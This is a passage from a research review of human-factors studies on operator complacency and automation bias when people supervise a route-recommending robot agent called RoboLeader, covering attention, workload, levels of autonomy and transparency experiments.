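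### Why one acceptance cannot identify the cause

An operator might accept RoboLeader's detour around fog that has already cleared. The operator may have skipped the message from command because RoboLeader is usually right, or may have read it but suspected that RoboLeader had detected a different danger. Either way, the operator gets one point on Wright and colleagues' measure of complacency. An operator who had no evidence and followed the override rule perfectly would accept all six wrong recommendations and get the highest possible score.

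Ignorance and complacency can also cause each other. An operator who skips command's messages may have no evidence by which to judge a recommendation, and accepting it is then the best choice available. Skipping the messages may have been the mistake, depending on how much time and attention reading them would have taken. Conversely, Wright and colleagues argue that operators who cannot see the relevant facts or the agent's reasoning have no reason to take part in the decision. Missing information could therefore lead operators to disengage, and supplying it might reduce wrong acceptances by getting them involved again.

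Chen and colleagues distinguish "reliance", how far an operator depends on the agent instead of consulting other sources, from "compliance", whether the operator does what the agent suggests. An operator can comply after reading every report or refuse without reading any. A log of accepted routes records compliance, but telling complacency from informed deference also requires knowing what the operator consulted.

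Researchers can learn more by asking for a decision before showing the advice. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants predicted whether a job candidate should be hired, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. They earned money for each correct answer. In a convoy, this method would show whether an operator who accepted a bad detour had first judged the original road safe.

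Deferring to the agent does not by itself prove automation bias. If an operator is right 90% of the time and the agent is right 95% of the time, the operator should defer when they disagree, as long as their errors are independent and wrongly accepting a recommendation does as much harm as wrongly overriding one. To distinguish sound deference from bias, researchers need to observe many decisions by each operator and vary what the operator knows separately from how reliable the agent is.

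## The view that operators have too little attention to check

An operator who has the authority and the facts to reject a bad recommendation may still accept it because something else needs attention at the time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once, so that manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People tend to give the automated task less attention because a machine that has worked well so far seems to need the least watching.

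In the convoy, the operator must divide attention between reading command's messages and searching for armed people. Nobody else will find these people, but RoboLeader will recommend a route even if the operator hasn't read the messages.

### The 1993 flight simulations

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave forty people a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed.

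For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants whose routine alternated. But when people had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they caught the missed ones very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

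Distance from control cannot easily explain that last result. Removing the steering and fuel management tasks was enough to restore people's performance, even though the routine still did the same job and left them just as far from control of the monitoring task.

The comparison between constant and alternating routines also suggests that people stop watching a machine partly because its performance never changes. This may be true even if the performance is bad, because some of the constant routines were consistently poor. However, the participants never had to accept or reject a recommendation. The experiments show that competing tasks can make people miss a machine's failures, but they do not show that these tasks make people approve bad advice.

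### How trouble-free experience reduces checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's model starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to pay less attention when working with a particular automated system. This tendency depends on both the person, including their attitude to technology, and the system, including its reliability, its consistency and how much of the task it takes over.

An operator with this tendency may still check the agent when there is time, but under a heavy workload shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. The operator may then look less often at the information behind a recommendation, or look at it without taking it in.

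The operator then knows less about the situation, but nothing goes wrong as long as the agent is right. In the model, this shift of attention can produce two kinds of mistake when the agent is wrong. If the agent fails to report an event, the operator misses it, which researchers would usually call complacency. If the agent recommends a bad route, the operator approves it, which researchers would usually call automation bias.

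The model also includes feedback from experience. If a convoy operator skips command's messages during a busy stretch and approves a detour that turns out to be right, the operator has saved effort without doing harm, and so has a reason to skip the messages next time. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to what psychologists call learned carelessness, in which people who neglect a precaution without suffering for it come to regard it as unnecessary. A failure that the operator notices lowers trust and prompts more checking.

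These two kinds of feedback are unlikely to balance. Every good recommendation encourages the operator to check less, but a bad one encourages more checking only if the operator finds out it was bad. If an operator approves a needless detour and the robot arrives safely, the operator may never learn that the original road was clear, and will remember the detour as another success. The 1993 routine that alternated between good and poor performance may have kept people alert because each poor stretch gave them new failures to notice.

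*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulation of how people perform with automation, built as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of variable reliability, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. This suggests that complacency does not require an attitude such as overconfidence, and that learning from uneventful experience may be enough. But a simulation that fits known results does not prove that people work the same way.

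The attention view and the distance view both involve a loss of situation awareness, but they imply different remedies. If attention is the problem, an operator relieved of other tasks should start checking again even if the agent keeps all its authority. An operator given more tasks should accept more wrong recommendations even if the agent's role and the information on the screen stay the same.

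### A RoboLeader that makes mistakes

Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes tested people with an error-prone mediator agent in an experiment reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). Forty people each searched the video feeds of four ground robots for ten armed insurgents. At the same time, they had to reroute robots around hostile areas and towards new priorities, reset four gauges whenever one went out of range, and type answers to spoken questions that came every thirty seconds. Each person did two missions of about half an hour, one with twice as many people on the streets as the other.

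Chen and Barnes divided the participants into four groups of ten and gave each group a different version of RoboLeader. Two versions were prone to false alarms, recommending new routes when nothing had happened. The other two were prone to misses, leaving the participant to notice some events and reroute the robot by hand.

| Version of RoboLeader | Events that needed a new route | Events it handled | False alarms |
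|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms, "60%" reliable | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Prone to false alarms, "90%" reliable | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Prone to misses, "60%" reliable | 10 | 2 | None |
| Prone to misses, "90%" reliable | 10 | 8 | None |

The "60%" label overstates the performance of the miss-prone version, which handled only two events in ten. The figure would be 60% if the agent's silence at ten moments when nothing happened were also counted as correct.

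Participants knew which kind of mistake to expect and roughly how reliable their agent was. They could also easily check its recommendations, because every real event had an icon on the map and false alarms had none.

Participants found 52 to 73 percent of the insurgents with the miss-prone versions, depending on the version and the mission, and 72 to 96 percent with the versions prone to false alarms. However, participants with a miss-prone agent knew more about the overall situation, correctly answering 30 to 40 percent of the questions about it, compared with 16 to 26 percent for the others. Chen and Barnes did not track eye movements, but they infer that these participants kept scanning the map for events that RoboLeader might miss and so had less attention for the video.

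The extra rerouting does not seem to explain why participants found fewer insurgents. They had to plan eight routes themselves with the less reliable miss-prone agent and only two with the more reliable one, but the number of insurgents they found did not differ significantly between the two. Having to keep watching probably reduced the number they found more than drawing routes did. Checking the agent therefore makes a wary operator do worse at another task.

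Before the missions, participants filled in a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it flexibly. Among those whose agent handled only two events in ten, people with high scores dealt with 73 percent of the routes and people with low scores with 60 percent. When the agent handled eight events in ten, both groups dealt with 76 percent. With the agents prone to false alarms, attentional control made no significant difference to how people handled routes.

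Chen and Barnes found no sign that participants with poor attentional control were saving their effort for the tasks they thought most important, because with miss-prone agents these participants did worse across the different tasks. Chen and Barnes suspect a limit on ability more than a deliberate strategy. Trust did not explain the difference either, since people with high and low attentional control gave RoboLeader similar trust ratings. A warning can help if operators have chosen to check less, but those who cannot keep up need fewer tasks or a display that takes less effort to scan.

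The experiment provides more evidence about noticing what an agent leaves out than about approving what it proposes. Chen and Barnes report how well people handled routes overall, but not how many false alarms they accepted. The task was also much easier than judging a detour from a message that arrived minutes earlier, because people could spot a false alarm by glancing at the map.

### Four hours with little to do

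If competing tasks cause complacency, giving the operator less to do might prevent it. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of thirty people who had very little to do for four hours. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, while automation planned the vehicles' schedules, sometimes badly. The system asked participants to consider a new plan every ten, twenty or thirty minutes, depending on their group.

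Participants worked three to a room, with snacks, magazines and a second screen for the internet. Required tasks took up only about 2 percent of their time. They made extra work for themselves, such as replanning without a prompt from the system, which brought their busy time to about 11 percent. They still spent almost half the session distracted, meaning they paid no attention to the display. Some read or checked their phones, and some talked with their backs to the screen.

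People who paid more attention tended to do better, but the relationship was loose. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues counted the second-best participant as distracted for almost a third of the session, yet this person scored only 1 percent below the best. This participant looked back at the display periodically, often enough to help the automation when needed.

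Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, put the same person's distraction at 45 percent and tried to teach others that person's habit. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions. In one session, chimes in their headphones prompted them to pay attention, and the rate of the chimes rose and fell in a repeating cycle. The chimes made no significant difference to performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them.

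These students were distracted only 12 percent of the time, so most hardly needed prompting, and some found it confusing to hear a chime while they were already watching. The most distracted student did better than the group average with the chimes and worse than average without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues take this as a hint that alerts might help people whose attention drifts. But this is a single case, and the student scored lower in the session with the chimes, which came first, than in the session without them.

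People in the 1993 experiments monitored well when they had no other task, but those sessions lasted half an hour. Over four hours, people find other things to do, and a phone can draw their attention from the display as much as a fuel gauge can, so a designer cannot keep an operator's attention just by removing work. But an operator who looks away may still do well by looking back at the right moments. The boredom studies measured how quickly and how often people found and destroyed targets, so they do not show whether distracted people approved worse plans.

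### When checking is worth the time

How much checking is enough depends on what it can save and what it costs. An operator should check a recommendation when

chance of an error × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the time spent checking

The override rule covers what to do once the operator has evidence, while this rule covers whether to gather it. Suppose a needless detour delays the convoy by eight minutes, or 480 seconds. A check takes the operator thirty seconds and reveals three out of four needless detours. For simplicity, assume that a second of the operator's attention is normally worth as much as a second of the convoy's time.

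If RoboLeader is wrong one time in five, a check saves an average of 1/5 × 3/4 × 480 = 72 seconds. The check takes only thirty seconds, so the operator should make it. If the camera feeds then fill with people and each second of attention becomes three times as valuable, the same check uses the equivalent of 90 seconds, and the operator should accept the recommendation without checking it.

| How often the agent is wrong | Average saving from a check | Worth it in a quiet stretch (cost 30 seconds)? | Worth it in a busy stretch (cost 90 seconds)? |
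|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 120 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | 72 seconds | Yes | No |
| 1 in 20 | 18 seconds | No | No |

RoboLeader was wrong one time in three in the convoy experiments. With these invented figures, participants should have checked every recommendation, however busy they were. An agent that needs so much checking may not be much help. Chen and Barnes cite an analysis by Wickens and Dixon, who combined the results of earlier experiments and found that automation less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than none. RoboLeader was just below that level in the convoy experiments, although the comparison is loose because it recommended routes and the analysis covered alerts.

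Making checks easier can make them worthwhile, even if the operator and the agent stay the same. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, participants had to look at two monitors, one for the robots and one for a gunner's station. People with good attentional control followed the alerts less when the system was prone to false alarms. In the later RoboLeader experiment, everything was on one monitor, and people with good attentional control showed no such reluctance. Chen and Barnes suggest that this was because participants could easily verify a recommendation by looking for an icon.

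The chance that checking reveals an error matters just as much. If the operator has no information about the detour, that chance is close to zero, and even a quick check wastes time. An operator who appears too busy to check may have learned that checking rarely shows whether a recommendation is right. Better information would then help more than a lighter workload.

The rule leaves out two effects of checking. A check can mislead the operator into rejecting a good recommendation, and the expected harm from that should be subtracted from the saving. A check also shows the operator how reliable the agent is, which is useful for later decisions. An operator who never checks is unlikely to notice if the agent's error rate rises from one in twenty to one in three. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when none would be worth making for the current decision alone.

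### The dispute over the word "complacency"

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that an operator who checks at the optimal rate is not complacent, even if some errors get through. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, so an error may occur while they are rightly looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers therefore have to work out how often the operator should have checked and then show that the operator checked less often.

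This objection affects much of the evidence. In the example above, an operator whose agent is wrong one time in five should skip the check during busy stretches, and will then accept every bad recommendation that arrives in them. Each acceptance would count as a sign of complacency in Wright and colleagues' score. In the 1993 experiments, people with a constant routine caught fewer failures than people with an alternating one. To call that complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, one would also need to know how much their steering and fuel management would have suffered if they had watched more closely.

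In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more sweeping criticism, arguing that "complacency" only relabels the failure it is supposed to explain. An investigator learns that a crew missed a warning and concludes that they were complacent, but the only evidence for their complacency is the missed warning. Such an explanation fits any accident, so no finding could refute it.

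Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that these concepts rest on a large body of experiments, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that they lead to falsifiable predictions.

The most useful separate measure of complacency is where people look. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed a machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. In other experiments, complacency persisted even when researchers moved that display to the center of the screen, so where people look does not fully explain it.

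These findings address Dekker and Hollnagel's objection better than Moray and Inagaki's. Eye tracking provides evidence of reduced checking that does not depend on the missed error, so explaining the error by reduced checking is no longer circular. But an operator who checks less than others may still check enough. To judge that, an experimenter has to set a standard for adequate checking, which requires deciding how much the operator's other tasks matter.

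Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add that mistakes that often seem to come from complacency may instead come from complex decision-making under uncertainty. In their view, how a person uses a computer's help depends on the details of each case, the person's skills and the computer's design. An operator might check an easy recommendation properly and misjudge a hard one, and an average over both would hide the difference.

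The word is still useful for checking that falls short of a stated standard.

### Questionnaires about complacency

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, a questionnaire might identify them before they supervise robots. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's 1993 questionnaire includes an item on whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Singh and colleagues sorted the items into four groups, which they named confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

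Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people online twelve of the original sixteen items, the only ones they could obtain. The answers did not fit either the four groups or a single scale well. People's scores were also almost unrelated to how closely they said they would monitor a machine in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy.

The researchers also wrote ten new items. Some were about using automation to reduce one's workload, and these did not predict monitoring. The others were about monitoring itself, such as whether constantly watching an automated system is a waste of time. People who agreed with such statements tended to say they would monitor less (a correlation of −0.38). With the new items added, the researchers could explain 14 percent of the variation in people's answers, up from about 1 percent.

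This is only modest support for the new scale, because people who call monitoring a waste of time can be expected to say they would do little of it, and nobody in the study had a machine to monitor. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that imagined behavior may differ from real behavior and recommend testing the scale with eye tracking. The result does suggest that willingness to use a machine is largely separate from willingness to monitor it, so a high score on the older questionnaire is weak evidence that someone will fail to check.

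Boredom questionnaires have not done better so far. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how easily their nine students said they got bored and how well they performed, and the best and worst performers had the same boredom score. The attentional control questionnaire did predict how people handled a miss-prone RoboLeader, perhaps because its questions are about an ability rather than an opinion of machines. But only twenty people used the miss-prone versions, which is too few to justify choosing operators by their scores.

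## Does a more autonomous agent lead to less checking?

The distance view predicts that as an agent takes over more of the work, operators will check it less and so accept more of its mistakes. Several researchers have varied how much an agent does while people supervise simulated vehicles. Most measured how much people noticed, how hard they had to work, or how well they coped after the automation failed. Very few counted how often people accepted a bad decision.

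### Two RoboLeader studies with no loss of awareness

In the first RoboLeader study in 2010, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned thirty people to work with or without the agent. Each person did one mission with four robots and one with eight, searching for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs. Six times per mission, a robot needed a new route because of an obstacle or an intelligence report. People without RoboLeader had to notice the event and redraw the route themselves, while people with RoboLeader received a new route that they could accept or change.

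Missions averaged 20.7 minutes with RoboLeader and 23.8 minutes without it. If planning routes by hand keeps people informed, those without the agent should have known more about the mission. Chen and colleagues tested this by blanking the screen five times per mission and asking a question, such as which areas the robots had searched. With four robots, people scored an average of 2.4 with the agent and 2.3 without it. With eight robots, they scored 1.2 with the agent and 1.3 without it. Doubling the number of robots roughly halved the scores, but the agent made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the out-of-the-loop problem had not appeared.

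They did report what they considered complacent behavior. Participants had to click on a robot's small video picture to enlarge it before they could identify a target, and people with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often. RoboLeader may have changed how people searched the video, but it planned routes and did not look for targets, so the clicks don't measure how carefully people checked those routes. The missions with RoboLeader were also shorter, which left less time for clicking, and people who clicked less did not find significantly fewer targets.

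In a follow-up reported in 2011, Chen and colleagues varied the agent's share of the work in finer steps. Twenty-eight people used four ground robots to corner a slow-moving truck while watching the robots' video for insurgents. Each person did four missions of about twenty minutes, each with a different kind of help.

| RoboLeader's help | What the participant did | Participants who cornered the truck |
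|---|---|---|
| None | Plotted each robot's route point by point | 63% |
| Partial | Chose where each robot should go, and RoboLeader planned the way there | 96% |
| Partial, with bar graphs | The same, with a display of how well the robots were closing in | 86% |
| Full | Accepted, changed or rejected RoboLeader's destinations and routes | 86% |

The gap between 96 and 86 percent amounts to three people. A separate score for how well the robots surrounded the truck was highest with full help. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated their workload at about 64 without help and 58 with it. They found 61 to 64 percent of the insurgents in every condition, and their awareness of the mission did not differ between conditions. Their awareness depended more on how often they played video games than on how much RoboLeader helped.

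Both studies are evidence against the idea that operators lose track of what is happening as soon as they hand over planning, but five questions per mission are a coarse test and could miss a moderate decline. Neither study included deliberately bad recommendations, so neither directly tested whether operators would accept them.

### A convoy with three levels of help

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) switched to a convoy of three vehicles, much like the one in the later transparency experiments. Thirty people each did three missions, which took 25 to 40 minutes. Without help, they stopped and started the vehicles to keep them at the right distances and changed the route by hand to avoid hazards. With partial help, RoboLeader maintained the distances. With full help, it also suggested new routes and applied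 them if the participant approved. In all three missions, participants watched camera feeds for armed people and vehicles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| | No help | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats spotted | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Share of mission time spent looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

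Workload fell significantly at each step. Awareness was slightly higher with more help, but not significantly so. The step from partial to full help matters most for the distance view because RoboLeader then took over choosing the route. On average, people spotted threats and answered questions about as well with full help as with partial help.

Full help did seem to hurt some participants. Those who scored well on a test of spatial orientation, which requires imagining oneself facing another way, spotted the most threats with partial help and fewer with full help. Those who scored poorly improved with each increase in help, and with full help the two groups did about equally well. Wright and colleagues suspect that full help failed to keep the high scorers engaged. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort or interest, and participants' pupils were smallest on average with full help.

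There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The smaller pupils may only mean that the task had become easier. A second test of spatial ability, in which people compared drawings of cubes, did not show the same pattern. The researchers also divided participants by attentional control and gaming experience, and with this many comparisons, one may stand out by chance. The skilled participants also got worse at spotting armed people, a task RoboLeader did not perform. Boredom could explain that decline, but this would not show that they approved routes more carelessly.

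The eye tracker comes closer to measuring whether people checked the routes. The map showed the hazards and the suggested detours. Participants looked at it much less when RoboLeader helped them, but mainly because they no longer had to use it to keep the vehicles apart. When RoboLeader also took over route planning, the share of time they spent looking at the map fell by less than one percentage point. They looked at the message window slightly more with this added help, though never for more than 0.3 percent of their time. So people kept looking at the relevant part of the screen when the agent began to choose the route. They may still have thought less about what they saw there, since a person can look at a suggested detour without evaluating it.

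### Approving each action or vetoing exceptions

At step 5 on the scale of automation, the operator has to approve each action, which researchers call management by consent. At step 6, called management by exception, the operator can only veto actions. If less direct control makes operators more complacent, they should do worse at step 6.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both arrangements with manual control. Each participant controlled up to four simulated aircraft in a search for targets, using decision aids that varied in accuracy. According to Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, management by consent produced the best performance and the highest situation awareness. But a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

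Comparing consent with veto is complicated because the two arrangements treat silence differently. Suppose an agent makes eighteen recommendations, twelve right and six wrong, as in the later convoy experiments. An operator judges half of them perfectly and is too busy to respond to the other nine, of which six are right and three are wrong. If the agent needs consent, none of those nine go ahead, which counts as six wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances. If the agent can act unless vetoed, all nine go ahead, which counts as three wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections. The operator checked the same amount in both cases. A rise in wrong acceptances under a veto system may therefore be a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't show that people have become complacent.

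Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with twelve people, most of them students or military personnel. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to attack targets on a tight schedule. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, they had a table of times, and at the next, a color-coded timeline. At the third, the computer also showed busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. At the highest, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed this within a window of up to thirty seconds.

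Participants were occasionally told by chat message that a target was no longer on the list. Anyone who missed the message or failed to act on it could wrongly destroy that target. With automatic firing, this error is very similar to an operator wrongly accepting a recommendation after being given the evidence against it.

Participants destroyed eight such targets, and the number did not differ significantly between the levels of automation. The errors were somewhat more common with the plain table and with automatic firing than with the two levels in between. Cummings and Mitchell interpret the errors under automatic firing as a sign of automation bias. They argue that these participants knew what was going on and still let the computer fire, because this group answered questions about the current situation best, though that advantage was only marginally significant.

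That is possible, but people who fired the weapons themselves made the same mistake, and automatic firing cannot have misled them. With only three people in each group, one inattentive participant could also produce the whole pattern. Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight errors came in sessions with thirteen unexpected events, and one came in sessions with seven. The busier sessions offered more chances to make the error, nominally 36 against 24, but that does not account for a sevenfold difference. This result fits the attention view better than the distance view.

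Participants who received recommendations but made the decisions themselves performed worst of all in the busy sessions. They kept asking for delays to smooth out busy periods the computer had predicted, and they treated predictions for ten or fifteen minutes ahead as just as certain as those for the next five. Cummings and Mitchell regard this level as the closest of their four to management by consent, which had done best in the 2002 experiment.

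### Operators who ignored a planner's prompts

If operators lose track of the situation because they do too little, a designer might ask for their approval more often. In a similar test, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had participants supervise a network of different kinds of unmanned vehicles while an automated planner prompted them to consider a new plan at one of three rates. Participants could accept the planner's proposals, reject them or try to change them by hand (Clare et al., *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*). They could also ask for a new plan at any time.

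More frequent prompts raised participants' workload and worsened both their performance and the vehicles'. In surveys after the trials, about 35 percent of participants expressed frustration. Those who did poorly tended to disregard the prompts, replan rapidly on their own, and have negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. People with video game experience went along with the planner more and did better.

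These operators were too involved rather than complacent, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Cummings and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong proposals, so the correlation does not show that accepting a planner's proposals is generally wise. With a worse planner, the same operators might have outperformed those who accepted its proposals. But the experiment does show that an operator can take part in more decisions without making better ones, because each decision takes time from the others.

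### What eighteen experiments found together

Experiments with a dozen or even thirty people can easily miss real effects, so in 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of eighteen experiments from several fields that each compared at least two amounts of automation.

The work a machine can do can be divided into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might point out a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the drug. Under this scheme, a system is more automated if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

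Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each one, giving the same rank to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. A value of +1 means that a measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with amount of automation |
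|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation thus tends to help people while it works and leave them worse off when it stops working. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, where taller trees fall farther. The correlations show how consistent a trend was, not how large it was. An experiment with only two conditions gets a correlation of +1 or −1 whenever the difference is statistically significant, even if it is small.

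Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's. It showed no relationship with automation in four and rose in the other two, including Kaber and Endsley's task with the moving boxes. The sharpest trade-off came from Li, Wickens and colleagues, who had people control a simulated robot arm. More automation consistently went with better routine performance and lower workload, but poorer awareness.

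Onnasch and colleagues then asked whether the harm increases sharply when a machine goes from informing people to choosing for them. Six of the experiments compared systems that inform with systems that choose. In those six, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was only −0.34 across all the experiments. The researchers recommend that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

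The idea makes sense, because someone who has to choose an action must think through what the information means. But only two of the six experiments tested how people performed by hand after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and one of her coauthors, so the −0.90 is the average of two closely related results. RoboLeader crossed the same line in the 2013 convoy when it began to suggest routes. Awareness did not fall, but nobody had to take over after a breakdown.

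Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing the eighteen experiments reasonable, but they object more broadly to using such data for predictions. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather develop design principles from research in complex settings than deduce performance from a general rule. If they are right, an average over many different laboratory tasks is a poor guide to how an operator will perform with a particular team of robots.

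### Later tests with pilots and drivers

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated combat task that separated choosing a target from attacking it. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer made that decision too. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept control of the weapon.

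This is some of the better evidence for the distance view, because the computer had already found the target in both conditions, and giving up only the last step still slowed people's monitoring. But a pilot who responds more slowly does not necessarily approve more attacks on the wrong target, just as a convoy operator who takes longer to notice a fog icon may still notice it well before the detour comes up.

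*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of twenty-four US Army aviators who did several computer tasks at once. A program estimated each aviator's workload and could hand a task over to automation. In some sessions the aviators decided whether to hand it over, and in others the system did so without their consent. The aviators understood the situation much better when they made the decision, as the distance view would predict.

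In the study by Vogl and colleagues, aviators who chose to hand over a task relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching it needlessly. Those whose task was taken over against their will watched the automation more but understood less. Operators can apparently lose awareness without becoming complacent, at least in the sense of checking too little. The study varied who decided on the handover, not how much the automation did afterwards, so unwanted help may have a different effect from help that an operator has come to expect.

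Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position because they have to supervise the car and take over when needed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but this finding was not consistent. Studies also disagreed about whether the automation changed drivers' mental workload.

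### Losing awareness and accepting bad advice

The evidence supports the early part of the distance view better than its conclusion. People who hand over more of a task are often worse at taking it back, and they sometimes understand less of what is going on. That doesn't necessarily mean they will accept more bad recommendations, because rejecting advice and taking over a task require different things. An operator who takes over after a breakdown has to work out a whole plan and carry it out with skills that may have faded. To reject RoboLeader's detour, the operator only has to notice one reason why it is unnecessary and leave the convoy on its existing road. An operator might know enough to do this even if they know too little to plan a route.

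The 2014 meta-analysis cannot settle how often lost awareness leads people to accept wrong advice, because Onnasch and colleagues took participants' failure to notice wrong advice before following it as evidence of lost awareness. That inference may often be right, but it assumes the connection that proponents of the distance view need to prove. The researchers also grouped experiments that asked participants directly what they knew with experiments that recorded participants' errors.

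None of the RoboLeader studies from 2010 to 2013 properly tested whether a more autonomous agent leads to less checking. A proper test would change only the operator's role, keep the agent's mistakes and the information on the screen the same, and count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In the three that varied how much RoboLeader did, the researchers did not count wrong acceptances, and operators working without its help had no recommendations to accept. Chen and Barnes tested an error-prone RoboLeader, but they varied its mistakes and not the operator's role.

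Research on automated decision aids outside the RoboLeader program has looked at wrong acceptances more directly. Wright and colleagues conclude from work by Manzey and colleagues (2008) and Reichenbach and colleagues (2010) that no level of automation seems to prevent people from following wrong advice. This contradicts the distance view's main prediction. Wright and colleagues also write that such errors have causes other than complacency.

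## Does more information stop operators accepting bad recommendations?

In the two convoy experiments, Wright and colleagues counted how often operators approved bad recommendations and how often they turned down good ones, which the earlier RoboLeader studies had not done. They kept RoboLeader's authority the same throughout and varied what operators could read before deciding. If operators approve bad detours because they lack information, giving them more should reduce those approvals.

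Sixty people, with an average age of about 21, completed each experiment. They trained for around ninety minutes and had to score at least 90 percent on a test of the tasks before the missions began. The researchers excluded the three people who fell asleep during the first experiment and the two who fell asleep during the second, so the results leave out some of the least attentive operators.

Each experiment had three groups of twenty participants. The first group got RoboLeader's recommendations without reasons, the second also got a reason for each one, and the third got the reason and the age of the report behind it. Each participant received eighteen recommendations, six of which were wrong.

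### What the second experiment added

In the first experiment, the map showed one possible hazard on the planned road and nothing about the detour. The second experiment added two possible hazards on the detour.

In the first experiment, RoboLeader gave its reasons as short phrases such as "dense fog". In the second, it listed every hazard on both routes and rated each one's weight in the recommendation as high, medium or low. The third group also saw how many hours ago each report had come in.

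People who got reasons in the second experiment therefore had both more facts and a fuller explanation than those who got reasons in the first. Comparing the two experiments isolates the effect of the extra facts only for the groups that got no reasons, because they saw the same message in both.

### Fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections

| | Wrong acceptances (out of 6) | Wrong rejections (out of 12) | Right decisions (out of 18) |
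|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reason | 3.25 | 0.75 | 14.1 |
| Experiment 1, reason | 1.14 | 0.93 | 15.9 |
| Experiment 1, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Experiment 2, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| Experiment 2, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Experiment 2, reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

When the agent gave no reasons, operators who could see the hazards on both routes accepted an average of 1.00 of the six bad recommendations, compared with 3.25 for those who could see only the hazards on the planned route. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the researchers' measure, the extra icons clearly reduced complacency.

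But operators who saw the extra icons also rejected more good recommendations, an average of 3.75 instead of 0.75. Over eighteen decisions, the average operator avoided about two bad detours but turned down three more good ones. Each good detour they rejected left the convoy on a road with a real hazard. Their total score was slightly lower, though that difference could easily be chance.

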